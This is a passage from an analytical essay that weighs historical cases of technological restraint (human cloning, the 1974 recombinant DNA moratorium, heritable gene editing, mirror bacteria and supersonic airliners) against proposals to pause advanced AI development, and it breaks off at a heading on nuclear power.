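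Scientists in Shanghai then cloned a primate from body cells. They treated the fused eggs with two substances that help the egg reset the donor's DNA, as *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018) describes. BioWorld reported that 79 transferred embryos made from fetal cells produced two healthy babies. Cells from adult monkeys did worse, producing 22 pregnancies and two babies that both died young, according to HealthDay's *Cloning by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer Feasible in Monkeys*. Copying a living adult would require adult cells.

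Rhesus monkeys proved harder to clone. *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports one live birth from 484 transferred cloned embryos, and that infant died within 23 hours. A body cell's DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active, and the egg has to rewrite them in a few days. When the team compared the clones with embryos made by injecting a sperm into an egg, they found that this rewriting was incomplete in the clones, whose placentas were overgrown and contained calcium deposits.

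The team therefore gave the clone a different placenta. They removed the inner cells of a cloned embryo, which become the body, and injected them into an ordinary embryo whose own inner cells they had removed. The ordinary embryo's outer layer formed the placenta. They transferred 11 of these combined embryos, and one produced a healthy male who was still alive more than two years later.

| Monkeys cloned | Surrogates | Surrogates pregnant | Live births | Healthy survivors |
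|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab-eating macaques, fetal cells (2018) | 21 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Crab-eating macaques, adult cells (2018) | 42 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Rhesus, usual method (2024) | 96 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Rhesus, replaced placenta (2024) | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Across the four groups, 166 surrogates had 52 pregnancies and three healthy infants, or about one healthy infant for every 55 surrogates. Cloning might work better or worse in people than in monkeys, and one success among seven surrogates is too little to show that the new placenta method is reliable. Still, the rates are in line with the 1 to 3 per cent of embryos that Liao and colleagues give for most mammals, and breeders clone animals at those rates. So a human clone is not biologically impossible, but someone who wanted one would probably need dozens of women as surrogates, nearly all of whom would lose their pregnancies or never become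 pregnant.

### Why nobody seems to have tried

Greely, a law professor at Stanford, was more surprised that nobody after 2013 even announced a plan to clone a human than that nobody succeeded. He called it "a real mystery". Laws alone are a poor explanation, because many countries have never banned cloning and a determined group could move to one of them, as Clonaid moved from West Virginia to the Bahamas.

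Karpf puts more weight on how scientists work. The biologists in WIRED's story would have had to deceive their university's review board and falsify reports for years, and they would all have lost their careers if anyone found out. Cloning also needs a laboratory, a team and a great deal of money, and private investors rarely pay for science that uncertain. The monkey results fit this explanation, since 55 surrogates would be hard to keep secret. But career penalties did not deter He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who went to prison after children were born from embryos he had edited, and there is no obvious reason why they would have deterred every would-be cloner.

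Danger to mothers and babies probably deterred most doctors. Irving Weissman, who chaired the National Academies panel, said in HealthDay's *Scientists Urge U.S. to Ban Human Cloning* that the success rate in animals was "astonishingly low" and that the number of human eggs needed was hard to imagine. The panel expected no responsible doctor to try cloning a human, but thought that others might if there was no ban. The United States never passed a ban, yet there seem to have been no attempts apart from those claimed by Clonaid and the two fertility doctors. The panel may therefore have underestimated how well informal restraint would work.

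Lack of demand seems to be at least as important. Couples who cannot conceive can use in vitro fertilisation, with donated eggs or sperm if needed. Cloning would add something only for people who can produce neither, or who want a copy of a particular person. Greely doubts that the wish for a copy has disappeared, since parents still lose children and there are more self-regarding billionaires than ever. He also hesitates to believe the public has understood that a clone would only be a new baby with the same genes. Demand may also have shifted to choosing and changing children's genes, as a reader of Karpf's essay suggested.

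The respectable reason to clone human embryos had been to obtain stem cells. Doctors hoped to use a patient's own clone to grow tissue that the patient's body would not reject. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, without an egg or an embryo, and he and James Thomson did the same with human cells a year later. *Cloning for medicine* (Le Roux, 2016) reports that experts by then regarded cloning as largely replaced in that field. This left fewer scientists with a reason to practise the hardest steps of cloning, though it did not change the motives of anyone who wanted a cloned baby.

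Until about 2013, scientists' inability to clone a human is almost enough to explain why nobody had done it. After that, the best explanation combines several obstacles. A cloner would have needed a skilled team and many women to provide eggs and carry pregnancies, and would have risked prison or disgrace, while hardly anyone wanted a human clone. Nobody knows which of these obstacles would have been enough on its own.

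### The five tests

How long people have refrained from cloning a human depends on when it became feasible. Dolly was announced 29 years ago, but in 1998 Seed was willing to clone a human and didn't know how. Counting from Mitalipov's embryos, the restraint has lasted 13 years, and counting from the first cloned monkeys, only eight. A strict reader could still say it is unproven that a human clone can be brought to birth.

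Concern about harm clearly played a part, but it is hard to separate from the technical problem because the failures are miscarriages and dying infants. The case therefore shows little about what people would do if cloning were safe. The National Academies panel deliberately left that question open, but the Council of Europe's protocol also condemns cloning as contrary to human dignity, an objection that would remain even if cloning were safe.

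The restraint has apparently held even in countries with no ban. It also held in the United States when, by the panel's account, private fertility clinics had many of the tools and no federal regulator. This is the most useful part of the case for advocates of an AI pause, who often hear that nobody can hold back a technology once its tools are widespread, as critics say AI's inputs are. However, the clinics had the microscopes and eggs but lacked the skill that took Mitalipov's group years to acquire. A pause on superintelligence would also have less room for failure, since one cloned child would not have endangered anyone else.

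The restraint on human cloning has lasted so far, and there is little sign of pressure on it. *30 years since Dolly the sheep* (Dushyanthen, 2026), a review, describes cloning as one tool among many, useful for studying disease and for conservation. The start-up described in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) wants to edit embryos, not to clone people.

The commercial case for cloning humans is weak. No large company expected to make its fortune from cloned babies, and the researchers with the best chance of producing one wanted stem cells or laboratory animals. The Shanghai team told National Geographic (*Monkey Clones Created in the Lab. Now What?*, 2018) that it did not intend to use its method on humans. People do use cloning where there is a market for it. Greely notes that several companies clone dogs and livestock for customers, and that the world's champion polo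 team has played on cloned ponies for years.

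## Have scientists kept their promises not to do certain gene research?

Few scientists who could have cloned a human had to promise not to. In three other fields, biologists made explicit promises or asked their colleagues to make them. In 1974, laboratories stopped certain kinds of gene splicing for as long as the field's leaders had asked. A Chinese scientist ignored a published consensus against editing embryos that would become children. The most recent appeal concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to build.

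### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory phoned Berg to object because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Berg consulted other colleagues and then postponed the *E. coli* step, according to Fredrickson (1991), *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, when it wrote its rules on gene splicing.

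Within two years such experiments had become much easier. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA to leave "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut this way will join. At a conference in June 1973 Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. The scientists present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and Berg became its chairman.

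The committee published its answer in July 1974 as a one-page letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for care in experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. The deferral was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or could stop the new molecules from spreading. The 11 signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they asked for an international meeting early the next year.

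Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both helped organise it and nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim is hard to check, but no one seems to have documented a breach. Scientists also had a reason to comply, because they earn credit by publishing and publishing a forbidden experiment would have been awkward. They kept a smaller promise from the same years less well. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, wanted laboratories to sign a memorandum about precautions before they received his hybrid viruses. Fredrickson notes that a number of the researchers who signed did not keep to it.

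In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume the paused research. Berg had chosen the guests, some 90 of them American and the rest from 12 other countries. The most useful idea came from a session on "biological containment" led by Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, which proposed working with bacteria and carrier DNA too weak to survive outside a laboratory. With this safeguard, the participants agreed that most work could restart.

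*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sets out the rules they settled on. Researchers were to match containment to the estimated risk, on four levels. The lowest required laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks and a shower on the way out. A short list of experiments stayed off limits, including cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. On the last morning only four or five people voted against the statement. They included James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but had called for an end to the moratorium two days before the vote, and Cohen, who objected to voting on wording he had not seen.

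An NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal money. The full guidelines followed in July 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines graded each experiment separately for physical and biological containment. For the middle biological grade, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH did not loosen the rules much until the end of 1978. Berg and Singer write that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools taught them.

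The pause therefore lasted about seven months, and the strict rules that replaced it lasted almost four years. When the scientists went back to work, they knew hardly more about the hazards than when they had stopped. They relied instead on containment, the other condition in the 1974 letter. Reassuring evidence came later, notably at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, where experts dismissed the fear that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could turn into a dangerous germ.

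### Why the 1974 moratorium worked, and who was left out

The organisers had asked scientists to stop only two types of experiment, and had scheduled the meeting that could end the stop. Resuming was practical because biologists could build the weakened bacteria themselves. Most of the people giving up the experiments had signed the request, including Boyer and Cohen. After Asilomar, the NIH funded the vast majority of the work and could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules.

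Fear of outside control also helped. On the third evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and workplace regulators. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach their own agreement by noon the next day. Congress later considered several bills and passed none.

Critics objected to this arrangement. During the meeting the activist group Science for the People circulated an open letter demanding that the moratorium continue until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes him and makes the fullest version of the complaint. It points out that the organisers kept ethics and biosecurity off the agenda, that nobody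 came from the developing world, and that the people who recommended resuming work stood to gain most from it. The participants also didn't consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, although genetically modified crops later became the main public controversy.

Berg and Singer reply that ethics was left out deliberately, partly for lack of time and partly because applications such as altering people seemed too remote. The narrow agenda is probably one reason that 150 people could finish in four days. A wider one might not have prevented the later fight over crops, since Europeans who disliked modified food might have disliked it whatever a conference in California had discussed. The damage to trust is clearer. Fredrickson, who was not hostile to the scientists, describes half a decade of recriminations afterwards, with town meetings and lawsuits. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*,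 argues that this kind of self-regulation gives scientists autonomy in the short run but causes distrust later.

The moratorium does well on four of the five tests. Laboratories had already done similar experiments, so the research was feasible, and scientists stopped because they were worried about harm. As far as anyone knows, the moratorium bound everyone who mattered, and it lasted until the people who had called it agreed to end it. It does less well on the value of what scientists gave up. Careers were at stake, but the Asilomar report says the techniques had no practical application yet. The feared harm also turned out to be slight. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists can stop when asked, but it tells us little about whether they would stay stopped if the danger proved real.

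### Heritable gene editing and He Jiankui

The second case is heritable editing, meaning genetic changes that people would pass on to their descendants. It soon began to look practical after biologists developed CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in 2012 and 2013. In March 2015 Berg, David Baltimore and others proposed a worldwide moratorium on it. In December the American, British and Chinese academies held a summit in Washington. The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the statement by the summit's organising committee, called it "irresponsible" to make children this way until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached broad agreement on the particular use. Researchers could edit embryos in the laboratory but were not to start a pregnancy with them. The committee also wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis".

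This was weaker than the 1974 letter because the committee spoke only for its own members, and nobody had asked the world's fertility doctors and embryologists to agree to anything.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing* reports that he had recruited seven couples in which the man had HIV under control and the woman did not have the virus. He aimed to disable a gene called CCR5 so that the children would resist HIV infection later in life, not to stop the fathers from passing on the virus. Losing the gene may make some other infections more dangerous. Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* (2019) reports that he and his collaborators had forged ethics papers.

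On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of illegal medical practice, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). The court counted three gene-edited babies. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) reports that he pleaded guilty and received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000).

Not all other scientists reacted by calling for a stop. The news broke just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong. The summit's organisers judged the risks too great for clinical trials, but in the same statement they said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials (quoted in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*).

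### The 2019 call and its critics

In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They included Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the leading developers of CRISPR, and Berg signed again. MIT Technology Review's *CRISPR experts are calling for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports that they suggested five years might be appropriate. Governments would voluntarily promise not to approve any clinical use during that time. Afterwards, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, justified the use openly and had broad agreement at home. Laboratory research on embryos could continue, and so could treatments that edit a patient's body cells.

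George Daley, dean of Harvard Medical School, asked who would decide when to lift a moratorium on creating gene-edited babies, and feared that it would encourage legislators to prohibit all clinical work. In WHYY's *Call for global moratorium on creating gene-edited babies*, Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR with Charpentier, said she did not want to "drive people into hiding". By contrast, in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Proposed Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing is a Welcome First Step*, Marcy Darnovsky welcomed the call but hoped that a full debate would end in a permanent agreement to give up heritable editing.

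Doudna's objection seems the weaker one, because He Jiankui worked in secret when there was no moratorium to drive him there. Daley's is harder to answer, because the 1974 letter came with a date for a meeting and a group of people able to end the pause, while the 2019 call only suggested a number of years and left the rest to governments. Five years after that call, in March 2024, the international framework it proposed still did not exist. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* describes the present arrangements as fragmented and largely voluntary. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and recommended reviewing it within three years, but no review had appeared by the end of 2025.

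National rules turned out to be much stricter than the debate suggested. A 2019 estimate was that about 30 countries barred clinical use. In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries and found that 96 had some relevant policy document. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* breaks down the policies of those 96 in detail.

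| Policy | Starting a pregnancy with edited embryos | Editing embryos in the laboratory only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Unclear | 3 | 6 |
| Permits | 0 | 11 |
| No policy on this point | 18 | 56 |

The survey team was not neutral. Françoise Baylis had signed the 2019 call, and two other members worked for the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing. But the team published the documents behind each classification, so anyone can check them. A more serious limit is that the survey counted guidelines and treaties alongside statutes, and a guideline may carry no penalty. *Response to Levrier re* (Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn, 2021) replied to a critic that the survey had classified the texts as written, without guessing how courts or legislatures might later change them. Even so, the rules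 in 75 countries already required more than the voluntary, temporary promise of 2019.

### Does one breach mean failure?

If the aim was that no one should make a gene-edited child before society agreed, the effort failed within three years of the first summit. It failed in the way Pollack had feared in 1971, when he told students that nobody should do the first, messiest experiments in secret and then announce the result at a press conference. He Jiankui's experiment produced three children, and any descendants they have may inherit the changes. No inspector caught him beforehand, and the world learned of the experiment because he chose to make it public.

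People usually judge laws less harshly than that. A law against fraud can work well even though some people commit fraud, as long as the penalties keep the number down. A court imprisoned He Jiankui within 14 months of his announcement, and China's health ministry was drafting tighter rules within four. He had acted as if he expected acclaim, and the next person will not expect it. It is hard to tell how much of the caution since then comes from his punishment, because editing embryos is also still unsafe and few parents need it.

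The right standard depends on how much harm a single breach can do. The lenient standard seems fair for heritable editing, because three edited children do not threaten everyone else, and the wider social harms that campaigners fear would require many more. Many advocates of a pause on superintelligence need the strict standard, so this case should worry them.

Heritable gene editing is in one respect a stronger example of restraint than cloning, because someone has shown that it can lead to live births. Its value is modest, since couples who risk passing on a disease can nearly always have their embryos screened and choose a healthy one. Scientists have held back mainly out of concern about harm. The restraint has lasted since 2015 with one known breach, though at least one start-up now wants to end it.

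### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that no one should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror germ might grow in a person, an animal or a plant without setting off the usual defences. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. The group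 published a 300-page technical report at the same time. In its worst case, as McCarty and Moorhouse summarise it in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, the organisms spread across the world, infect people fatally and drive vulnerable species to extinction.

At Asilomar in 1975, scientists agreed that work could resume with weakened bacteria. The mirror-life group rejected similar built-in safeguards as insufficient because a failure could be impossible to reverse, and it proposed no date for resuming work. It did not object to research on mirror-image molecules, which chemists want for drugs that the body breaks down slowly.

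They had a practical reason to speak early, since nobody had yet built a career, a company or a weapon on mirror cells. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed, thinks a mirror cell is "probably quite some ways off", and estimates run from 10 to 50 years, according to *The story of mirror life (2025)*. The organisers planned meetings for 2025 to test the findings and discuss what to do, with the National University of Singapore among the hosts, according to *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*. In late 2026, two years after the warning, even the shortest estimate puts a mirror cell most of a decade away, so nobody has yet had the means to defy the appeal.

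Mirror bacteria therefore fail the feasibility test for now, and the fifth test cannot yet apply. Concern about harm plainly motivated the warning. It is unknown whether everyone who matters will follow it, since it commits only the 38 people who signed it, and a laboratory that wanted to continue would need only money and skill.

Still, this comes closest to the example that Yann LeCun's comparison with the jet engine called for, a technology that people decided to stop before it worked. It is harder to tell whether they were right than it was for recombinant DNA. Biologists could test weakened *E. coli* safely and learn that they had worried too much. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous without taking the risk that the warning describes. The signers are reasoning from what biologists know about ordinary cells, and they concede that much is uncertain.

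### How few people had to agree, and how little they gave up

Eleven people signed the 1974 letter, and about 150 endorsed the guidelines that replaced it. The 2019 call had 18 authors and the mirror-life warning had 38. A small group was enough in 1974 because only a few laboratories could splice DNA and their leaders knew one another. CRISPR is cheaper and easier to use. By 2018 far more people could edit an embryo than attended summits, and the man who broke the consensus had not helped to write it.

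The organisers also left the commercially valuable work out of their promises. In 2015 two American institutions were fighting over CRISPR patents that some observers thought could bring in more than a billion dollars in royalties. The 2019 call for a moratorium exempted treatments for body cells, so a company could respect it and lose very little. The mirror-life group likewise exempted mirror-image drugs. Molecular biologists in 1974 had no products to protect. Berg and Singer date the steady growth in products from recombinant DNA to the mid-1980s, when the NIH had already been loosening its rules for more than five years.

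## Why did supersonic airliners disappear?

In the 1960s most of the aircraft industry saw supersonic travel as the next step after the jet airliner, and in 1964 Time magazine expected supersonic aircraft to "start crisscrossing the country in the early 1970s". In the early 1970s aircraft makers, unlike the biologists who paused gene splicing, were trying to sell a machine that already flew. Yet no airline has carried passengers faster than sound since 2003. Public opposition, an American rule and the cost of flying all contributed, to different degrees for different aircraft.

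### Three government projects

Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build Concorde together, with heavy penalties if either withdrew. According to a British review that year, the aircraft was unlikely to be profitable but was still worth considering because everyone else was going supersonic. The Soviet Union built the similar Tupolev Tu-144. In June 1963 the American airline Pan Am reserved six Concordes, and the next day President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would subsidise its own supersonic airliner.

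*Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016), a paper calling for the return of supersonic travel, describes how the American project went wrong. Kennedy wanted an aircraft that flew at Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, and the plan was for up to 300 passengers. Concorde flew at Mach 2 and held at most 128. Air friction at Mach 3 makes aluminium too hot, so Boeing's winning design, the 2707, needed a titanium airframe, which the company never found a way to make. Kennedy had also wanted manufacturers to pay at least a quarter of the cost, but no bidder offered more than a tenth. The companies apparently did not expect to make much money from it.

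### Sonic booms and the Oklahoma City tests

A moving aircraft pushes air aside, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of sound. A supersonic aircraft outruns these disturbances, so they pile up along a cone that trails behind it like the wake of a fast boat. The angle φ between the cone's side and the flight path satisfies sin φ = 1/M, where M is the Mach number, so at Mach 2 it is 30 degrees. People hear a boom like thunder when the cone reaches them. The cone sweeps over the ground for as long as the aircraft stays supersonic, so everyone near that part of the route hears the boom, not just people near the point where the aircraft "breaks the sound barrier".

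A sonic boom reaches a strip of ground about one mile wide for every 1,000 feet of the aircraft's altitude. Concorde cruised at around 52,000 feet, so a flight from New York to Los Angeles would have boomed over roughly 120,000 square miles, an area the size of New Mexico. By the usual formula, doubling the altitude cuts the boom's pressure by only about 40 per cent, and it also widens the strip.

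In 1964 the agency now called the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how well people would tolerate sonic booms. From February to July, military aircraft made up to eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. The city had reason to be tolerant, since one in four of its jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, according to Slate (2014). The Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate. But the FAA had not asked the residents or their elected officials, and it received 655 complaints in the first week.

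Pollsters from the University of Chicago interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times each. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reported that 73 per cent said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, and about a quarter said they could not. The FAA emphasised the majority, but residents knew that the test would end, and the booms came only by day and at predictable times. The FAA also rejected 94 per cent of the damage claims it received, and the American project lost the support of Oklahoma's own senator, Mike Monroney, as a result. Most people could probably have got used to the booms, but a national network would have exposed millions of people who couldn't.

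### Congress stops paying

Opposition became organised in the late 1960s. Richard Wiggs, a British environmentalist, founded the Anti-Concorde Project in 1966, bought full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and testified to Congress. American groups also campaigned against sonic booms, and critics worried about airport noise and the exhaust's effect on the upper atmosphere. Meanwhile, the planned weight of Boeing's aircraft grew to 750,000 pounds, and the prototype design was about twice as noisy as the specification allowed. In 1971 Congress voted to end the funding before Boeing had finished a prototype.

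Campaigners deserve some of the credit for that vote, but it only ended a subsidy. Boeing could have continued with its own money but did not. If the aircraft had looked profitable, campaigners would have needed a law to stop it.

### The 1973 rule

The FAA did write such a law, though only for flights over land and coastal waters. It proposed the rule in April 1970. In March 1973 it published the final rule and its reasons in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. The rule barred civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission.

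Some commenters asked the FAA to limit the loudness of the boom instead of the aircraft's speed. The agency replied that nobody could yet say what level was acceptable, and that pilots could always read their speed but had no instrument to measure a boom on the ground. Others wanted the FAA to forbid even test flights. It refused, writing that abandoning a new technology was no "rational substitute for its controlled growth". Companies could apply to fly supersonic in test areas, and an aircraft shown to make no measurable boom at the surface could get permission to do so elsewhere.

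The FAA also admitted that there was no emergency, since no supersonic airliner was about to enter service. It acted early so that companies would not "miscalculate" and design aircraft expecting it to eventually allow regular booms over land. It put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly, so the public would not bear the risk while companies experimented.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues in *It's Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* that the harm was exaggerated and that the rule may have been more about saving face. It cites tests in which paint chipped at a pressure of 5 pounds per square foot, while Concorde's boom measured 1.94. That is a good argument about damage, but the FAA had said that it wanted to prevent the disturbance itself. Concorde's 1.94 was also near the top of the range of boom pressures in Oklahoma City, where a quarter of residents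 objected. Saving face seems an unlikely motive, because the FAA proposed the rule while Congress was still funding Boeing's aircraft, which the rule would also have bound.

### What Concorde cost to fly

Airlines once held 74 options on Concorde. These options reserved places on the production line without committing the airlines to buy. In January 1973 Pan Am and Trans World Airlines gave up their options. According to Time, Pan Am had calculated that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as the Boeing 747, the wide-body jet that had entered service in 1970.

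The figures for full aircraft support Pan Am. Concorde carried one passenger 15.8 miles per gallon of fuel, and the 747 carried one 46.4 miles. At those rates, the flight of about 3,450 miles from London to New York took about 218 gallons per passenger on Concorde and about 74 on the 747.

| | Concorde | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 108 to 128 | 375 |
| Price quoted in 1973 | $46 million, with spares | $25 million |
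| Price per seat | $359,000 to $426,000 | $67,000 |
| Fuel per passenger, London to New York, full | 218 gallons | 74 gallons |

Concorde's speed made up for some of this, because a faster aircraft can make more trips. But even if crossing in four hours instead of seven had let it fly 75 per cent more trips than a 747, each seat would still have cost at least three times as much per trip to buy. Pan Am thought it might have to charge up to 20 per cent more than the first-class return fare of $888, or about $178 extra to save six hours on the round trip. Some first-class passengers might well have paid that, but Pan Am doubted that there were enough of them.

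Airlines had dropped more than 40 of the 74 options before the FAA published its final rule. Most of the cancellations also came before the oil crisis began in October 1973, although Dourado and Hammond write that many airlines cancelled when it hit. The rule may still have contributed to the early cancellations, because airlines had known about the proposal since 1970. Continental Airlines dropped its three options two days after publication and said that the rule was not a factor, according to The Press' *No Concorde purchase* (1973). It also said it could not make good use of the aircraft on its existing routes, but most of those were inside the United States, so the rule's speed limit there probably made some difference.

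The oil shock probably mattered more for keeping airlines from returning to Concorde. Continental had asked the manufacturers to consider it a possible later customer, but higher fuel prices made an aircraft that burned so much fuel harder to sell. Hansard (1976) records a British minister telling Parliament in June that only nine options had become firm orders, all from British Airways and Air France. The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including prototypes, and 14 carried passengers. They had needed about 150 sales to break even, so they would have lost money even if every option had become an order.

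Concorde began scheduled flights in January 1976. It reached Washington that year and New York in 1977, after a fight with the local airport authority over noise. In 1982 Air France dropped Washington and Mexico City because the flights were half empty, but British Airways kept two flights a day between London and New York. In July 2000 an Air France Concorde ran over debris on take-off, a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, and 113 people died. Flights resumed in November 2001, just after the September 11 attacks had reduced demand for air travel. When both airlines announced Concorde's retirement in 2003, Air France's chairman said the airline had lately been filling about 20 per cent of the seats (about 18 of 92), according to AVweb's *Boom Goes Bust*.

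The Soviet Tu-144 did much worse than Concorde. It carried mail between Moscow and Alma-Ata from 1975 and passengers from November 1977. It made 55 scheduled passenger flights in seven months before the Soviet authorities withdrew it after a fatal crash on a test flight. The route ran mostly over land, and no American rule applied to it. The aircraft was unreliable, so it is weak evidence of what a better one could have earned, but it shows that permission to fly over land was not enough to keep a supersonic airliner in service.

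### Did the rule remove the market that would have cut the cost?

Dourado and Hammond accept that the overland ban "merely contributed" to Concorde's failure, but their main complaint is that it stopped companies from developing later supersonic aircraft. Aircraft makers learn by building, selling and improving, and new products often start with rich customers. The natural first product would have been a small business jet, followed by larger and cheaper aircraft. Most business flights are over land, so the ban blocked this progression. In one survey of business-jet operators, most put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero under the ban and at 50 per cent without it. Forecasts of demand ranged from 180 aircraft over ten years to 600 over twenty, though most came from companies hoping to build one.

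In 1973, a commenter warned the FAA that no one would finance a small supersonic aircraft without knowing whether it could operate. The FAA answered that companies should weigh that risk against the market, and that the public should not bear it for them.

The argument is weakest for the first decades, when nobody knew how to make a quiet supersonic aircraft. That changed around 2000. Smithsonian Magazine describes how engineers at Lockheed Martin developed computer programs for designing aircraft with a much weaker boom, and how tests on a modified fighter confirmed their calculations. The design worked only for small aircraft. Gulfstream, a maker of business jets, saw a market, but the overland bans in the United States and Europe stood in the way. In 2011 the FAA told a public meeting that research had advanced far enough to revisit the rule. It did not propose a replacement, a limit on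 the boom's pressure at the ground, until *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). For these jets, the rule probably caused much of the delay.

In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, Dourado points out that airliners kept getting faster until the ban and are now slower than the Boeing 707 was in 1958. But the ban does not stop airliners from flying just below the speed of sound. In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98. Airlines preferred lower running costs, and Boeing dropped it for the slower, more economical 787. The preference for cheap travel over fast travel therefore seems to have been strong even where the extra speed was legal.

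Cost was the main reason Concorde had no successor of its size. Boom Supersonic, a company trying to revive supersonic travel, also says that Concorde "died because it was too expensive to operate", although it has a reason to blame Concorde's design rather than the market. Choice mattered more for Boeing's aircraft, which needed a subsidy that Congress refused, and it mattered most for the quiet business jet.

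### The five tests

Supersonic airliners were feasible, since Concorde made about 81,000 flights, but they had little value to those who gave them up. Pan Am and the other airlines turned down an aircraft they expected to lose money on, while Britain and France, which had the most pride invested in it, kept flying it for 27 years.

Concern about harm produced the American rule and helped to defeat Boeing's aircraft, but it did not ground Concorde. The rule applied only in American airspace, which was enough for its purpose because sonic booms over other countries do not disturb Americans. It has lasted for more than 50 years. The case is therefore good evidence that a country can forbid a use of a technology for decades, but it does little to show that people will give up a profitable machine.

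### Concorde or the business jet?

Advocates and critics of a pause can each find parallels between Concorde and AI. If frontier AI followed the same path, governments would pay for the most capable systems out of rivalry, while most customers would choose cheaper ones that were good enough. Development would stall without a ban. But that depends on customers not wanting the extra capability enough to pay for it, which advocates of a pause can't bring about.

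The quiet business jet is closer to what critics of a pause fear, because a rule written for an earlier aircraft cut off a promising line of development. Yann LeCun's comparison with banning the jet engine in 1920 does not quite fit, since Concorde was already flying when the FAA acted. The FAA limited speed because it could measure speed but could not define a tolerable boom. Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap on the computation used to train an AI system appeals for a similar reason, since computation is easier to measure than danger. The FAA's limit was easy to enforce, but it held back quiet aircraft along with loud ones, and the FAA took 53 years to propose something better.

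The FAA also knew that its speed limit would protect people on the ground, because aircraft flying below Mach 1 do not make sonic booms. A cap on computation lacks this advantage, because nobody knows of an amount of computation below which an AI system is sure to be harmless.

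## Why did nuclear power stall?

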